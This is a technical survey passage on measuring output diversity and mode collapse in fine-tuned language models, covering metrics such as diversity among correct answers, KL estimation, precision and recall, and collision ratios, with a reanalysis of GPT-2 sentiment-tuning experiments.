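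Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read each model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it solved, those with a success rate under 5%. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These checks show that the base model's correct answers were not all luck, but they cover few problems.

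The critics' automatic check covers five benchmarks, but it relies on an 8-billion-parameter model that may misjudge reasoning or accept tidy solutions more readily. Guessing also doesn't explain the code results well, since a program has to pass every test. On balance, plain pass@k probably exaggerates the base model's advantage in mathematics, though some narrowing looks real. Researchers still disagree about whether other kinds of RL can extend the range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base.

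### Variety among good outputs

For a single problem, pass@k depends only on how often the model is right. A model that always gives the same correct solution has a perfect score. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, point out that counting distinct correct solutions among k samples has a similar weakness, because the count also rises with accuracy. They propose measuring the probability that two correct answers use different solutions. With $q_c$ for the share of correct answers that use solution c,

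$$\text{diversity among correct answers} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2.$$

The table extends the example with two correct strategies. The balanced model uses each strategy half the time, and the narrowed model uses one 80% of the time and the other 20%.

| Score | Base | Balanced | Narrowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy of all answers, in nats | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Pass@8 | 0.996 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct strategies in 8 samples, on average | 1.80 | 1.99 | 1.83 |
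| Probability that two samples are both correct and different | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Probability that two correct samples are different | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

In both tuned models, entropy falls and the values in the three middle rows rise, so only the last row shows that the narrowed model has lost something and the balanced model has not.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, use scores of the kind in the fourth row, which they call effective semantic diversity. They asked Llama models and their tuned versions to write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a value on every test input, and two programs counted as having the same meaning if their outputs matched on all the tests. Models tuned with DPO or RL had higher effective diversity than base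 models or models with SFT alone, because far more of their programs were valid. Among valid programs only, they generally produced more duplicates than the SFT models.

Both results can be true, as the narrowed model in the table illustrates. A user who wants many different working programs benefits from the tuned model, even though the valid-only comparison, which researchers need to detect mode collapse, showed narrowing.

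As printed, the pairwise score for programs counts a valid program and a failing one as different. In the example above, the base model would score 0.625 and the balanced model 0.5, so removing errors would lower the score. The version for stories avoids this by multiplying the dissimilarity of two stories by both quality ratings. On 100 writing prompts, preference-tuned models scored higher on this version than base or SFT models, but their stories were less varied when the quality ratings were left out.

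d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench, whose verifiers report which solution an answer uses as well as whether it is correct. The tasks include colouring graphs, writing Python code and planning under constraints. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RL methods on five kinds of task, and diversity among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. On Python, the model could solve 73 of 128 held-out problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards. Because the measure considers only correct answers, fewer errors cannot produce this drop directly, although a change in which problems have enough correct answers could affect the averages.

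Stronger models can give even less varied answers. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was right every time, but it gave only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average. On the Python tasks, 512 attempts at a problem produced between one and four different solutions, although several hundred were possible. These results show that the correct answers were extremely concentrated, but not that fine-tuning was the cause, since there was no base model to compare. The verifiers also do not specify how often each solution should appear, and for many purposes one valid colouring is enough.

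## Testing how much of the target the model covers

A model can give only correct answers, with the right amount of variety, and still fit its target badly. The model that reverses the four-answer target's probabilities, so that A has 0.1 and D has 0.4, has the same entropy as the target, 1.28 nats, and all its answers pass a verifier. But its forward KL is 0.46 nats, because it gives A, the most common answer under the target, only a quarter of its target probability.

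To find this kind of error, the researcher has to compare the two distributions text by text. The method depends on whether the target is a formula or a set of examples.

### Targets written as a formula

A formula usually gives the target only up to a constant:

$$p(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x P(x).$$

For RL with a KL penalty, P(x) is $a(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$, where a is the base model and r is the reward. If a verifier accepts or rejects each text, P(x) can be a(x) for accepted texts and 0 for the rest. P is easy to compute for one text, but Z is the sum of P over every possible text.

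Importance sampling estimates such a sum from random draws, dividing each term by the probability of drawing it. Go and colleagues apply it to samples from the model being trained:

$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\frac{P(x)}{\pi(x)}\right].$$

Let w(x) = P(x)/(Zπ(x)), the ratio of a text's probability under the target to its probability under the model. Both KL divergences are then averages over the same samples:

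$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[-\log w(x)\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[w(x)\log w(x)\right].$$

The forward KL depends heavily on texts with a large w, which are the ones missing from a collapsed model's samples.

An example with the base model from the first section shows what goes wrong. That model gives the four good answers, A to D, probabilities of 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and the other half of the probability goes to wrong answers. If a verifier rejects the wrong answers, Z is 0.5 and the target is the usual 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives B, C and D a probability of one in a million each and gives A the rest. There is a 99.7% chance that 1,000 samples are all A. In that case, each sample has P/π = 0.2, so the estimate of Z is 0.2, which is 0.4 of the true value. With that Z, w is 1 for every sample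 and both KL estimates are 0, as if the model matched the target exactly.

The table compares the estimates from different samples. The margins are standard errors for 1,000 draws.

| Quantity | True value | Model samples only | Model samples with the correct Z | Base model samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 ± 0.02 |
| Reverse KL | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 ± 0.06 |
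| Forward KL | 7.0 | 0 | −0.37 | 7.0 ± 0.3 |

Researchers usually check importance sampling by looking for widely varying weights, which let a few samples dominate the average. That check misses this failure because all 1,000 weights are identical. Using the correct Z reveals the problem, because the estimated forward KL is then −0.37, and a KL divergence cannot be negative. The average of w is also 0.4 instead of 1, because the target gives probability 0.4 to A, the only answer in the sample. Comparing the Z estimated from the model's samples with an independent estimate is therefore a rough test of coverage.

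For the milder collapse, with probability 0.01 on each of B, C and D, 1,000 samples contain about ten of each, and the standard error of Z is 11%. Z is harder to estimate for long texts, because w is a product of ratios over hundreds of tokens. If log w is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, which corresponds to a reverse KL of 4.5 nats for the whole text, the standard error from 1,000 samples is nearly three times Z.

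The researcher can fix this by drawing some of the samples from another source. With a verifier, Z is the share of the base model's texts that pass. The texts that pass are also samples from the target, so the researcher can score them with the fine-tuned model and see that it gives B, C and D almost no probability.

Base samples fail in the opposite case, when acceptable texts are rare. The word "Wikileaks" appeared in about 8 of every million GPT-2 texts before Go and colleagues tuned the model to use it. A thousand base samples would contain no such text 99% of the time, and the estimate of Z would then be 0. A safer method is to draw half the samples from each model and divide P by the average of the two models' probabilities. The sample will then include texts that are common under either model, though it can still miss texts that are rare under both.

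Go and colleagues also checked their estimates of Z on a task where they could calculate the true value, because the reward depended only on whether a text contained "amazing" and they knew how often the base model used that word. The estimates converged to the true value under all four training objectives. However, each estimate was a running average over every sample since the start of training, when the model was still identical to the base model. The result is therefore less reassuring for someone diagnosing a finished model with samples from that model alone.

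### The likelihood of held-out texts

When the target is a set of examples, the researcher has samples from p but no formula for it. The simplest test is to set some examples aside before training and average the negative log-probability that the model gives them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log \pi(x)\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi).$$

The target's entropy H(p) is usually unknown, but it is the same for every model, so the difference between two models' scores is the difference between their forward KLs. In the four-answer example, a perfect model scores 1.28 nats, the reversed model 1.74, the base model 1.97 and the model with 0.97 on A 2.78. Held-out likelihood detects both the reversal and the collapse, whereas entropy among correct answers misses the reversal.

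The base model gets a higher likelihood than the collapsed one here, even though half its answers are wrong. Halving the probability of every good answer lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.69 nats per answer, while cutting B's probability from 0.3 to 0.01 lowers it by 3.4 nats each time B comes up. Likelihood therefore tests coverage well but is poor at measuring quality.

The average also doesn't show which kinds of text the model gives low probability, so it helps to group the held-out texts by kind. The collapsed model's score is 0.03 nats on A and 4.61 nats on each of the others. Stories could be grouped by ending or genre. A chatbot may give human stories a low probability just because people write in a different style, even if its own stories cover the same plots. Measuring how much each group's score changes from the base model partly corrects for this, since a general change of style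 should affect all the groups.

The likelihood also has to be computed over the same set of outcomes as the diversity measure. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the validation loss of their survey models does not directly measure the divergence they care about, because the loss includes the end marker and any probability on tokens that are not answer options, while their diversity measure uses only the listed options.

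### Precision and recall

Likelihood requires token probabilities. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, borrow a method from image generation that needs only texts. The support of a distribution is the set of texts that have any probability under it, and they use it to define precision (how plausible the model's texts are) and recall (how much of the target they cover):

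$$\text{precision} = \pi(\mathrm{Supp}(p)), \qquad \text{recall} = p(\mathrm{Supp}(\pi)).$$

Taken literally, recall is always 1 for an ordinary language model, because the model gives every text some probability. The way researchers estimate the supports from samples therefore determines what the measure detects.

Le Bronnec and colleagues take 4,000 reference texts and 4,000 texts from the model, convert them to embeddings with GPT-2 Large, and keep enough dimensions to preserve 90% of the variance. They draw a ball around each point that reaches its fourth-nearest neighbour in the same set. The region covered by a set's balls is the estimate of its support. Precision is the share of the model's points inside the reference balls, and recall is the share of reference points inside the model's balls. Both scores levelled off at about 3,000 samples. They rise towards 1 as the number of neighbours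 increases, so they are comparable only between tests with the same settings.

A test with news articles shows why it is better to report precision and recall than a single score. The reference texts contained world news and sport. One simulated model produced only world news, and another produced world news, sport, business and science in equal numbers. MAUVE, an earlier score that combines quality and diversity, was almost identical for the two models, but precision and recall distinguished the model that left out sport from the one that added business and science.

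Le Bronnec and colleagues gave ten-word openings of web pages to Llama-2, Mistral and Pythia models, including some instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than their base models. On a second task, writing Wikipedia-style biographies, the tuned models' recall rose considerably as the prompt included more example biographies, then levelled off. Adding examples therefore restored some of the missing variety, so low recall on a short prompt does not prove that training erased anything.

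They also compared models with each other on 50 creative writing prompts, for which they had no human reference. With Llama-2 70B Chat's texts as the reference, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83. Almost all of Mistral's texts fell within Llama's range, but they did not cover all of it. This comparison shows which of the two models has the broader range, but not whether either covers what people would write.

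The evidence that the scores match human judgement is limited. Le Bronnec and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in place of human raters and found that its quality ratings correlated with precision and its diversity ratings with recall. They left the instruction-tuned models out of the quality comparison because GPT-3.5 rated them all highly.

Recall detects modes that have vanished much better than modes that have become rare. If the model with 0.97 on A writes 4,000 texts, about 40 belong to each of B, C and D. The balls around those texts probably cover most of the reference texts in each mode, so recall could be high even though three modes that should have 60% of the probability have only 3%. Recall can be just as misleading with fewer texts. If only four of the model's texts belong to D, the fourth-nearest neighbour of each belongs to another mode, so the ball around each text stretches across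 the gap and may cover the whole of D. Le Bronnec and colleagues list sensitivity to outliers and dependence on the embedding model among the method's limitations.

Recall can fall short of 1 even when two sets of texts come from the same distribution, because the balls leave gaps. Scoring a second set of human texts in the same way gives a realistic ceiling. The scores also pool texts from different prompts, so a model that always continues a given prompt in the same way could still have high recall.

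### The collision ratio

The collision ratio from the first section works for one prompt at a time and needs no probabilities from the target, only several human answers. If $m_a$ of m people give answer a, Skobelev and colleagues estimate the human collision probability from pairs of different people:

$$\hat C = \sum_a \frac{m_a(m_a-1)}{m(m-1)}.$$

Summing the squares of the observed shares would also count each person as matching themselves. With five people and a true collision probability of 0.30, the estimate would average 0.44, making the target look much narrower than it is.

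Using average similarity instead of exact matches brings the ratio closer to 1. If unrelated answers in the four-answer example had a similarity of 0.5, the collapsed model's ratio would fall from 3.1 to 1.5. A ratio for programs therefore can't be compared with a ratio for survey answers.

The ratio can differ from 1 for several reasons, which Skobelev and colleagues separate by imagining many training runs on different samples from the target. Let b(x) be the average probability of answer x over those runs minus its target probability, and C(p) the target's collision probability. The expected ratio is

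$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\left[\sum_x \mathrm{Var}\big(\pi(x)\big) + \sum_x b(x)^2 + 2\sum_x p(x)\,b(x)\right].$$

Variance between runs and squared bias can only raise the ratio. The last term, the alignment between bias and target, is positive when the bias favours answers that are common in the target and negative when it favours rare ones. The next table applies the formula to the four-answer target, whose collision probability is 0.30.

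| Model | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats one training example chosen at random | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Gives A 0.97 in every run | 0 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 3.1 |
| Gives every answer 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.83 |
| Reverses the probabilities | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 1 |

Each run of the first model has collapsed completely onto one answer, but that answer varies between runs in the target's proportions, so the average over runs matches the target. Too little data can therefore cause collapse without a systematic preference for common answers. In the last row, squared bias and alignment cancel, so the ratio is 1 even though the model fits the target badly.

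A good fit does guarantee a calibrated ratio. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

$$\left|C(\pi) - C(p)\right| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)}.$$

The proof treats a collision as the average similarity over pairs of samples. Because similarity lies between 0 and 1, the two averages differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions over pairs, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions over pairs. Two independent samples have twice the divergence of one, so the averages differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence for a single sample.

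The bound is loose. For the model with 0.97 on A, the gap is 0.64 and the bound is 1.22, which gives no information because a gap can't exceed 1. The bound is useful only when the forward KL for the whole text is below one nat, and a divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over 300 tokens. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not informative for their programming results, which rely only on measurement.

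### Before and after fine-tuning on the target

To measure the three terms directly, Skobelev and colleagues created two artificial languages with known probabilities and trained 10,000 small models on each, 100 at each of 100 dataset sizes. In the first language, the models started from random weights that spread probability widely, with an average ratio of 0.24. After training, they were still over-dispersed on the smallest datasets, but the ratio was above 1 at most sizes.

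In the second language, the researchers first trained each model to concentrate on 32 common tokens, which gave a starting ratio of 5.2. After training on 500 sequences, the ratio was 4.5, and variance between runs contributed 3.9. The alignment term was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, where it accounted for at most 31% of the excess. On small datasets, the models were narrow mainly because each fitted its own sample too closely. The two languages also differed in model size and vocabulary, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the starting point.

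In the survey experiment, the researchers described a person to the model by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, then asked it to choose a lettered option. They compared the model's option probabilities with the real answers of at least 60 people from the same group. The table shows median ratios for 376 questions put to American adults in the General Social Survey. The middle column gives the highest median across all training set sizes.

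| Model | Before fine-tuning | Highest during the experiment | Largest training set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

Before fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen model had a ratio that looked right but a distribution that was wrong. Its median ratio was almost exactly 1, yet for every model and survey the median total variation distance from the human answers was at least 0.32, which means that at least 32% of the probability was typically on the wrong options. Fine-tuning on a little data then made the model much too narrow, and more data corrected this. A researcher who stopped before adding more data could have blamed supervised fine-tuning for a collapse that was due to a shortage of data.

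With the largest training sets, the median distance was between 0.06 and 0.11, so the models' answers had moved closer to the human ones in content as well as in variety. Median ratios were also close to 1, from 1.03 to 1.08, when the researchers compared the models with people whose answers they had not used to train the models or monitor the training. These people had answered the same questions the models trained on. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn how opinion varies on questions they train on, but leaves open whether that variety carries over to new questions.

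For programs, the researchers generated 32 solutions per problem and compared the structure of those that Python could parse. The ratios below use the same problems before and after fine-tuning on accepted human solutions from CodeNet, a collection of programming-contest entries. The last two columns give the share of all generated programs that parsed.

| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Parsed before | Parsed after |
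| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95% | 91% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14% | 90% |

All four ratios moved towards 1, two from above and two from below. Errors may account for part of the Qwen models' over-dispersion, because the models' programs only had to parse, whereas the human programs had all passed the contest's tests. Few of the larger Qwen model's programs parsed, possibly because it ran in its default reasoning mode with a limit of 1,024 tokens. As a result, only 986 of the 2,647 problems had enough usable programs for its comparison, against at least 2,569 for the others.

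### Pretrained models and their training data

Wu and Farnia found that pretrained models' very short continuations are less varied than their training data, and the same is true of longer continuations. With 8-token openings and 64-token continuations, the effective number was 11% lower than the training data's for GPT-Neo, 10% lower for Pythia and 6% lower for OLMo. With 32-token openings and 16-token continuations, it was only about 1.5% lower for all three.

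The measured gap depends partly on sample size. When Wu and Farnia increased their samples from 5,000 to 20,000, the training data's score rose faster than the models' scores, so the gap generally widened. The direction was the same for every model family they tested, including versions with about 7 billion parameters.

These results seem to conflict with Skobelev and colleagues' finding that enough training data brings diversity to the target's level, because pretraining raises the probability of example texts, as supervised fine-tuning does, and uses far more of them. But how much data is enough depends on how much there is to learn. The General Social Survey supplied up to 4.7 million answers to 376 multiple-choice questions, about 12,500 per question. Few web page openings recur that often, and their possible continuations are almost unlimited.

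Skobelev and colleagues' theory guarantees calibrated diversity only as the forward KL approaches zero, and Wu and Farnia's results don't suggest that their models are that close to their training data. A model with remaining error can be too narrow or too varied, though two of the three terms in the formula for the expected ratio contribute to narrowness. The two papers also measure different things, since Wu and Farnia's score mixes variation within a prompt with variation between similar prompts. The findings are therefore compatible, but the theory does not explain why all the pretrained models erred in the same direction. A test with many human continuations of each opening would allow a direct comparison.

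Wu and Farnia also propose a way to correct the gap after training. They generate ten continuations for each opening and change their weights as little as possible to raise the entropy to a threshold. They prove that if the threshold equals the data's entropy, the smallest change that reaches it cannot move the model further from the data on their chosen measure of divergence. In the four-answer example, the distribution closest to the collapsed model among those with an entropy of 1.28 nats gives A a probability of 0.46 and the other answers 0.18 each. Its forward KL is 0.06, compared with 1.50 for the collapsed model and 0.46 for the reversed model, which has the same entropy.

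The practical version weighs the size of the change against the gain in entropy instead of enforcing a threshold, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it. With 20,000 samples, it raised the effective number by about 3% to 4%. It can't restore a continuation that is missing from all ten candidates, so it suits modes that have become rare better than modes that have disappeared.

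## A complete diagnosis: GPT-2 tuned for positive sentiment

Entropy, comparisons of texts, quality scores and tests of fit each miss something that another can detect. Go and colleagues reported all four for the same models in 2023. Their main model was GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters and writes text that is often barely coherent by current standards, so the figures aren't typical of today's chatbots. The case is useful because the target is an explicit formula and they trained four models towards it, changing only the training objective.

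### One target, four objectives

The task was to make GPT-2 write texts with positive sentiment, without a prompt. A classifier gives each text x a probability φ(x) of being positive, and the reward is log φ(x). Go and colleagues justify the logarithm with a simple model of choice. If people pick one of several texts with probability proportional to φ, a reward model trained on their choices would learn log φ.

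They set β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model a, to 0.1. The formula for RL with a KL penalty then gives the target:

$$p(x) \propto a(x)\exp\left(\frac{\log \varphi(x)}{0.1}\right) = a(x)\,\varphi(x)^{10}.$$

Because φ is raised to the tenth power, a text with φ = 1 keeps its full weight, one with φ = 0.9 keeps 35% of it, and one with φ = 0.5 keeps about a thousandth. Among texts that the classifier scores at φ = 1, however, the target preserves the base model's proportions, so if GPT-2 writes positive texts about football, cereal and software, a model that matches the target does too.

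The four objectives were forward KL, reverse KL, total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and so treats them symmetrically. Training with reverse KL is equivalent here to RL with a KL penalty. The texts were at most 40 tokens long. Go and colleagues chose training settings that suited forward KL, their baseline, and used the same settings for the other three.

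### The results

The table gives the published measurements for the four finished models.

| Measure | Forward KL | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy | 159.09 (9.58) | 157.60 (8.91) | 158.04 (8.62) | 151.04 (7.99) |
| Self-BLEU-5 | 0.62 (0.01) | 0.65 (0.01) | 0.64 (0.01) | 0.70 (0.01) |
| Distinct-1 | 0.88 (0.01) | 0.88 (0.01) | 0.88 (0.01) | 0.87 (0.01) |
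| Perplexity | 58.87 (7.48) | 59.48 (5.25) | 59.67 (6.23) | 53.15 (4.14) |

The reverse-KL model has the lowest entropy, and its texts share the most phrases with each other. It also has the lowest perplexity, which Go and colleagues interpret as better quality. They calculated perplexity with Distil-GPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2. Distinct-1 barely differs between the models, but this version measures repetition within each text, so it shows only that the reverse-KL model's individual texts are no more repetitive than the others'.

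Go and colleagues describe their entropy measure as normalised by the number of tokens, but these values are too large to be entropies per token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its entropy cannot exceed 10.8 nats per token. The size of the values suggests that they are entropies of whole texts. If so, and if nearly all texts reach the 40-token limit, dividing by 40 gives the normalised values below. The third column is the exponential of the second, and the fourth is the logarithm of the published perplexity.

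| Objective | Entropy per token (nats) | Effective choices per token | Average negative log-probability under Distil-GPT-2 (nats per token) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | 3.98 | 53 | 4.08 |
| Total variation | 3.94 | 51 | 4.09 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 3.95 | 52 | 4.09 |
| Reverse KL | 3.78 | 44 | 3.97 |

This conversion is an inference, but the perplexities support it. A model's entropy can't exceed the average negative log-probability that another model assigns to its texts. For the forward-KL model, this bound holds only if the texts average at least 39 tokens, just under the length limit.

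The forward-KL model's entropy is 8.05 nats higher than the reverse-KL model's, so its effective number of texts is about 3,100 times larger. This ratio alone doesn't establish a severe collapse, because the reverse-KL model still has an effective number of about $4 \times 10^{65}$. The ratio also doesn't show how many kinds of text are missing. If a model lost half of its kinds of text, all equally common and equally varied, its entropy would fall by only 0.69 nats. To lose 8.05 nats in this way, it would have to keep only one kind in 3,100. Most of the gap more likely comes from a slightly narrower choice of words, which lowers entropy by 0.2 nats at every token.

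### Did the model keep only part of the target?

Go and colleagues conclude that the reverse-KL model captured a subset of the target, which they call mode collapse. Their best evidence is that this model achieved by far the lowest reverse KL but failed to reduce the other three divergences. The other three models reduced all four, and the Jensen–Shannon model did best overall. The reverse-KL model also had the highest average φ and moved a long way from the base model. We would expect this pattern from a model that avoids text that is unlikely under the target but also misses some of the text that is likely under it.

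The researchers estimated the divergences from each model's own samples. Samples from a collapsed model tend to make forward KL look too low, as the earlier four-answer example showed, so this bias is unlikely to explain the poor result. But forward KL over whole texts also adds up small differences in wording, so it can be large even if the model covers every subject and style in the target.

Self-BLEU gives direct evidence that the texts themselves are less varied. Its gap of 0.08 is much larger than the bracketed figures of 0.01, whereas the entropy gap is smaller than the forward-KL model's bracketed 9.58. The importance of this difference depends on what the brackets mean, which the table's caption does not explain. If they were standard deviations over individual texts, an average over 2,000 texts would be very precise and the entropy gap would be clear. That reading is unlikely, because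 a single repeated word changes the Distinct-1 score of a 40-token text by at least 0.025, more than twice the bracketed figure for that metric.

The numbers in brackets could instead show variation between training runs. Go and colleagues used three runs in another experiment. If they also used three here, the standard error of the entropy gap would be about 7 nats, so a gap of 8 nats would be inconclusive. The Self-BLEU gap would still be roughly ten times its standard error.

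The reverse-KL model's lower perplexity adds little to the case for high quality, because it could be entirely a result of lower entropy. The logarithm of perplexity is the generating model's entropy plus that model's divergence from the scoring model, Distil-GPT-2. On the converted figures, the reverse-KL model's entropy is 0.20 nats per token below the forward-KL model's. That alone would have lowered perplexity from 58.87 to about 48, but it fell only to 53.15. The reverse-KL model therefore diverges more from Distil-GPT-2, by about 0.20 nats per token, compared with 0.10 for the forward-KL model.

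The sample texts suggest that the reverse-KL model has a different advantage, which is that it rarely produces texts with low φ. Go and colleagues print six texts from each model with their φ values. All six from the reverse-KL model have φ = 1.00. Of the 18 from the other models, six have φ of 0.40 or less, and five of those are at 0.06 or below. Under the target, a text with φ = 0.40 keeps only about a ten-thousandth of its weight. A text with φ = 0.06 adds 28 nats more to the reverse-KL average than a text with φ = 1 and the same ratio of model to base probability. Avoiding such texts probably explains much of the reverse-KL model's lead on its own objective.

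It also means that some of the other models' extra entropy comes from errors. Suppose a third of their texts are errors, as in these samples, and the rest are as varied as the reverse-KL model's texts. Errors would then account for the whole gap only if their entropy were about 20 nats (0.5 nats per token) higher than that of the good texts. Some of the printed errors are close to gibberish, so a difference that large is possible, but errors seem more likely to explain part of the gap than all of it. Six texts per model are too few for a firm estimate. Measuring entropy and Self-BLEU only among texts with high φ would remove most of the doubt.

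The main omission from the tables is the target's own entropy and Self-BLEU, and they don't give these for untuned GPT-2 either. Go and colleagues mark higher entropy as better throughout, but the correct value is the target's, which is unknown. If it were close to 151 nats, the reverse-KL model would have about the right amount of variety and the others would have too much.

A researcher could obtain that reference with little compute. Since φ(x)¹⁰ never exceeds 1, a program can draw texts from GPT-2 and keep each one with probability φ(x)¹⁰. The kept texts are exact samples from the target, and the share kept estimates the normalising constant Z. Their average negative log-probability under the target estimates the target's entropy, and their Self-BLEU is the value to compare with that of the four models. Scoring the same texts with each model would show which kinds of positive text, if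 any, the reverse-KL model gives too little probability.

Without that test, mode collapse is plausible but not established. The reverse-KL model repeats more phrases and fits the target worse on three of four measures. Several of its printed samples read like promotional copy, including one about a best-selling author and another about a company that is "the pioneer of" digital art. Promotional copy may be the subset of the target that the model kept, or it may be what GPT-2's most positive texts usually look like, in which case the target is full of it too.

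### Low entropy in the other experiments

In the word-constraint experiments, reverse KL lowered entropy without significantly reducing the variety of the texts. The target words were "amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" and "Wikileaks", each of which GPT-2 used in 8 to 1,000 texts per million. In the version that can be compared with reverse KL, a text earns a reward of 1 if it contains the word and 0 otherwise. The table shows averages over the four words.

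| Measure | Forward KL | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of texts with the word | 0.45 (0.09) | 0.60 (0.12) | 0.66 (0.14) | 0.60 (0.20) |
| Self-BLEU-5 | 0.66 (0.02) | 0.67 (0.01) | 0.67 (0.01) | 0.66 (0.02) |
| Distinct-1 | 0.96 (0.00) | 0.96 (0.01) | 0.95 (0.01) | 0.95 (0.01) |
| Perplexity | 90.59 (11.74) | 80.52 (8.79) | 79.53 (8.80) | 79.49 (7.79) |

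Self-BLEU is practically the same for all four models. It showed a gap of 0.08 on the sentiment task, so the lack of one here is some evidence that the texts were about equally varied. Entropy depends on the probabilities at every token, so it can fall when word choices become slightly more predictable, even if the texts don't share more five-word phrases.

The first row also shows why a target matters. Even a perfect model would sometimes omit the word, because the penalty allows some texts without it. If β was again 0.1, the target multiplies the probability of a text containing the word by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, before rescaling. A perfect model would then use "amazing" in 96% of texts but "Wikileaks" in only 15%, and the average over the four words would be 65%. On that assumption, the Jensen–Shannon model came very close to the correct average and the forward-KL model fell well short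 of it.

Go and colleagues found that the forward-KL model was the worst of the four even when measured by forward KL, and they suspect noisy training. Each sampled text gets a weight that depends on p(x)/π(x). A text that is 1,000 times more likely under the target than under the model gets a weight of 1,000 with forward KL, compared with about 6 with Jensen–Shannon, so a few such texts can dominate a forward-KL update. Training with forward KL can therefore produce a model with worse coverage, although in theory it should give the best coverage.

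Reverse KL also gave the best results in a test on biographies, where the target required half the texts to contain more female than male pronouns and all of them to include a science word, but entropy again seemed lower. So a model can meet an explicit requirement for one kind of variety while its overall entropy falls.

To test whether the model's limits caused the narrowing, Go and colleagues chose a target that the model could represent exactly. They trained a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews to match the original GPT-2, which has the same architecture. Under reverse KL, entropy dropped sharply early in training, but the model then recovered and converged to the target. Under forward KL, the model made slow progress and moved further from the target in total variation.

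Entropy that is low partway through training may therefore recover later. The sentiment model might also have recovered with more training, since its run lasted 1,000 epochs and the film-review run lasted 8,000, although with smaller batches. But the sentiment target is probably harder to match, because the classifier scores a complete text, while GPT-2 has to choose each token before the rest of the text exists.

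Dymetman examines the case in which the model cannot represent its target, and illustrates it with a small artificial experiment. As β falls, reverse-KL training tends to concentrate the model on fewer valid outputs. A separate example with five possible outputs, three of them valid, shows that a model with high validity can still be a poor fit. One model is valid 93% of the time and has a total variation distance of 0.07 from the base model with its invalid outputs removed. Another is valid 98% of the time, but it gives a single output a probability of 0.88 and has a distance of 0.54. When β is small enough, reverse KL favours the second model.

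### Larger models

Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The differences in average φ between objectives persisted, but the published comparison across sizes does not show whether the differences in diversity did too.

In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) adapted DPO to use different divergences from the reference model. When they tuned GPT-2-large for film-review sentiment, reverse KL gave the lowest entropy, forward KL the highest, and Jensen–Shannon a value in between. They then trained Pythia 2.8B on human preferences between chatbot responses and generated 25 responses per prompt, with the following results.

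| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| Halfway between reverse and forward KL (α = 0.5) | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

The ordering of forward and reverse KL matches the GPT-2 result on both entropy and Self-BLEU. (The entropy scale is again unclear, since the values are too high for nats per token and too low for whole responses of ordinary length.) Jensen–Shannon was close to forward KL in the GPT-2 experiment, but here it is almost as narrow as reverse KL.

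The forward-KL model may also be more diverse because it learned less. Accuracy here appears to be the share of response pairs in which the model favours the response people preferred, so guessing would score 50%. The model scored 54.30%, so it had learned little of what the training was meant to teach.

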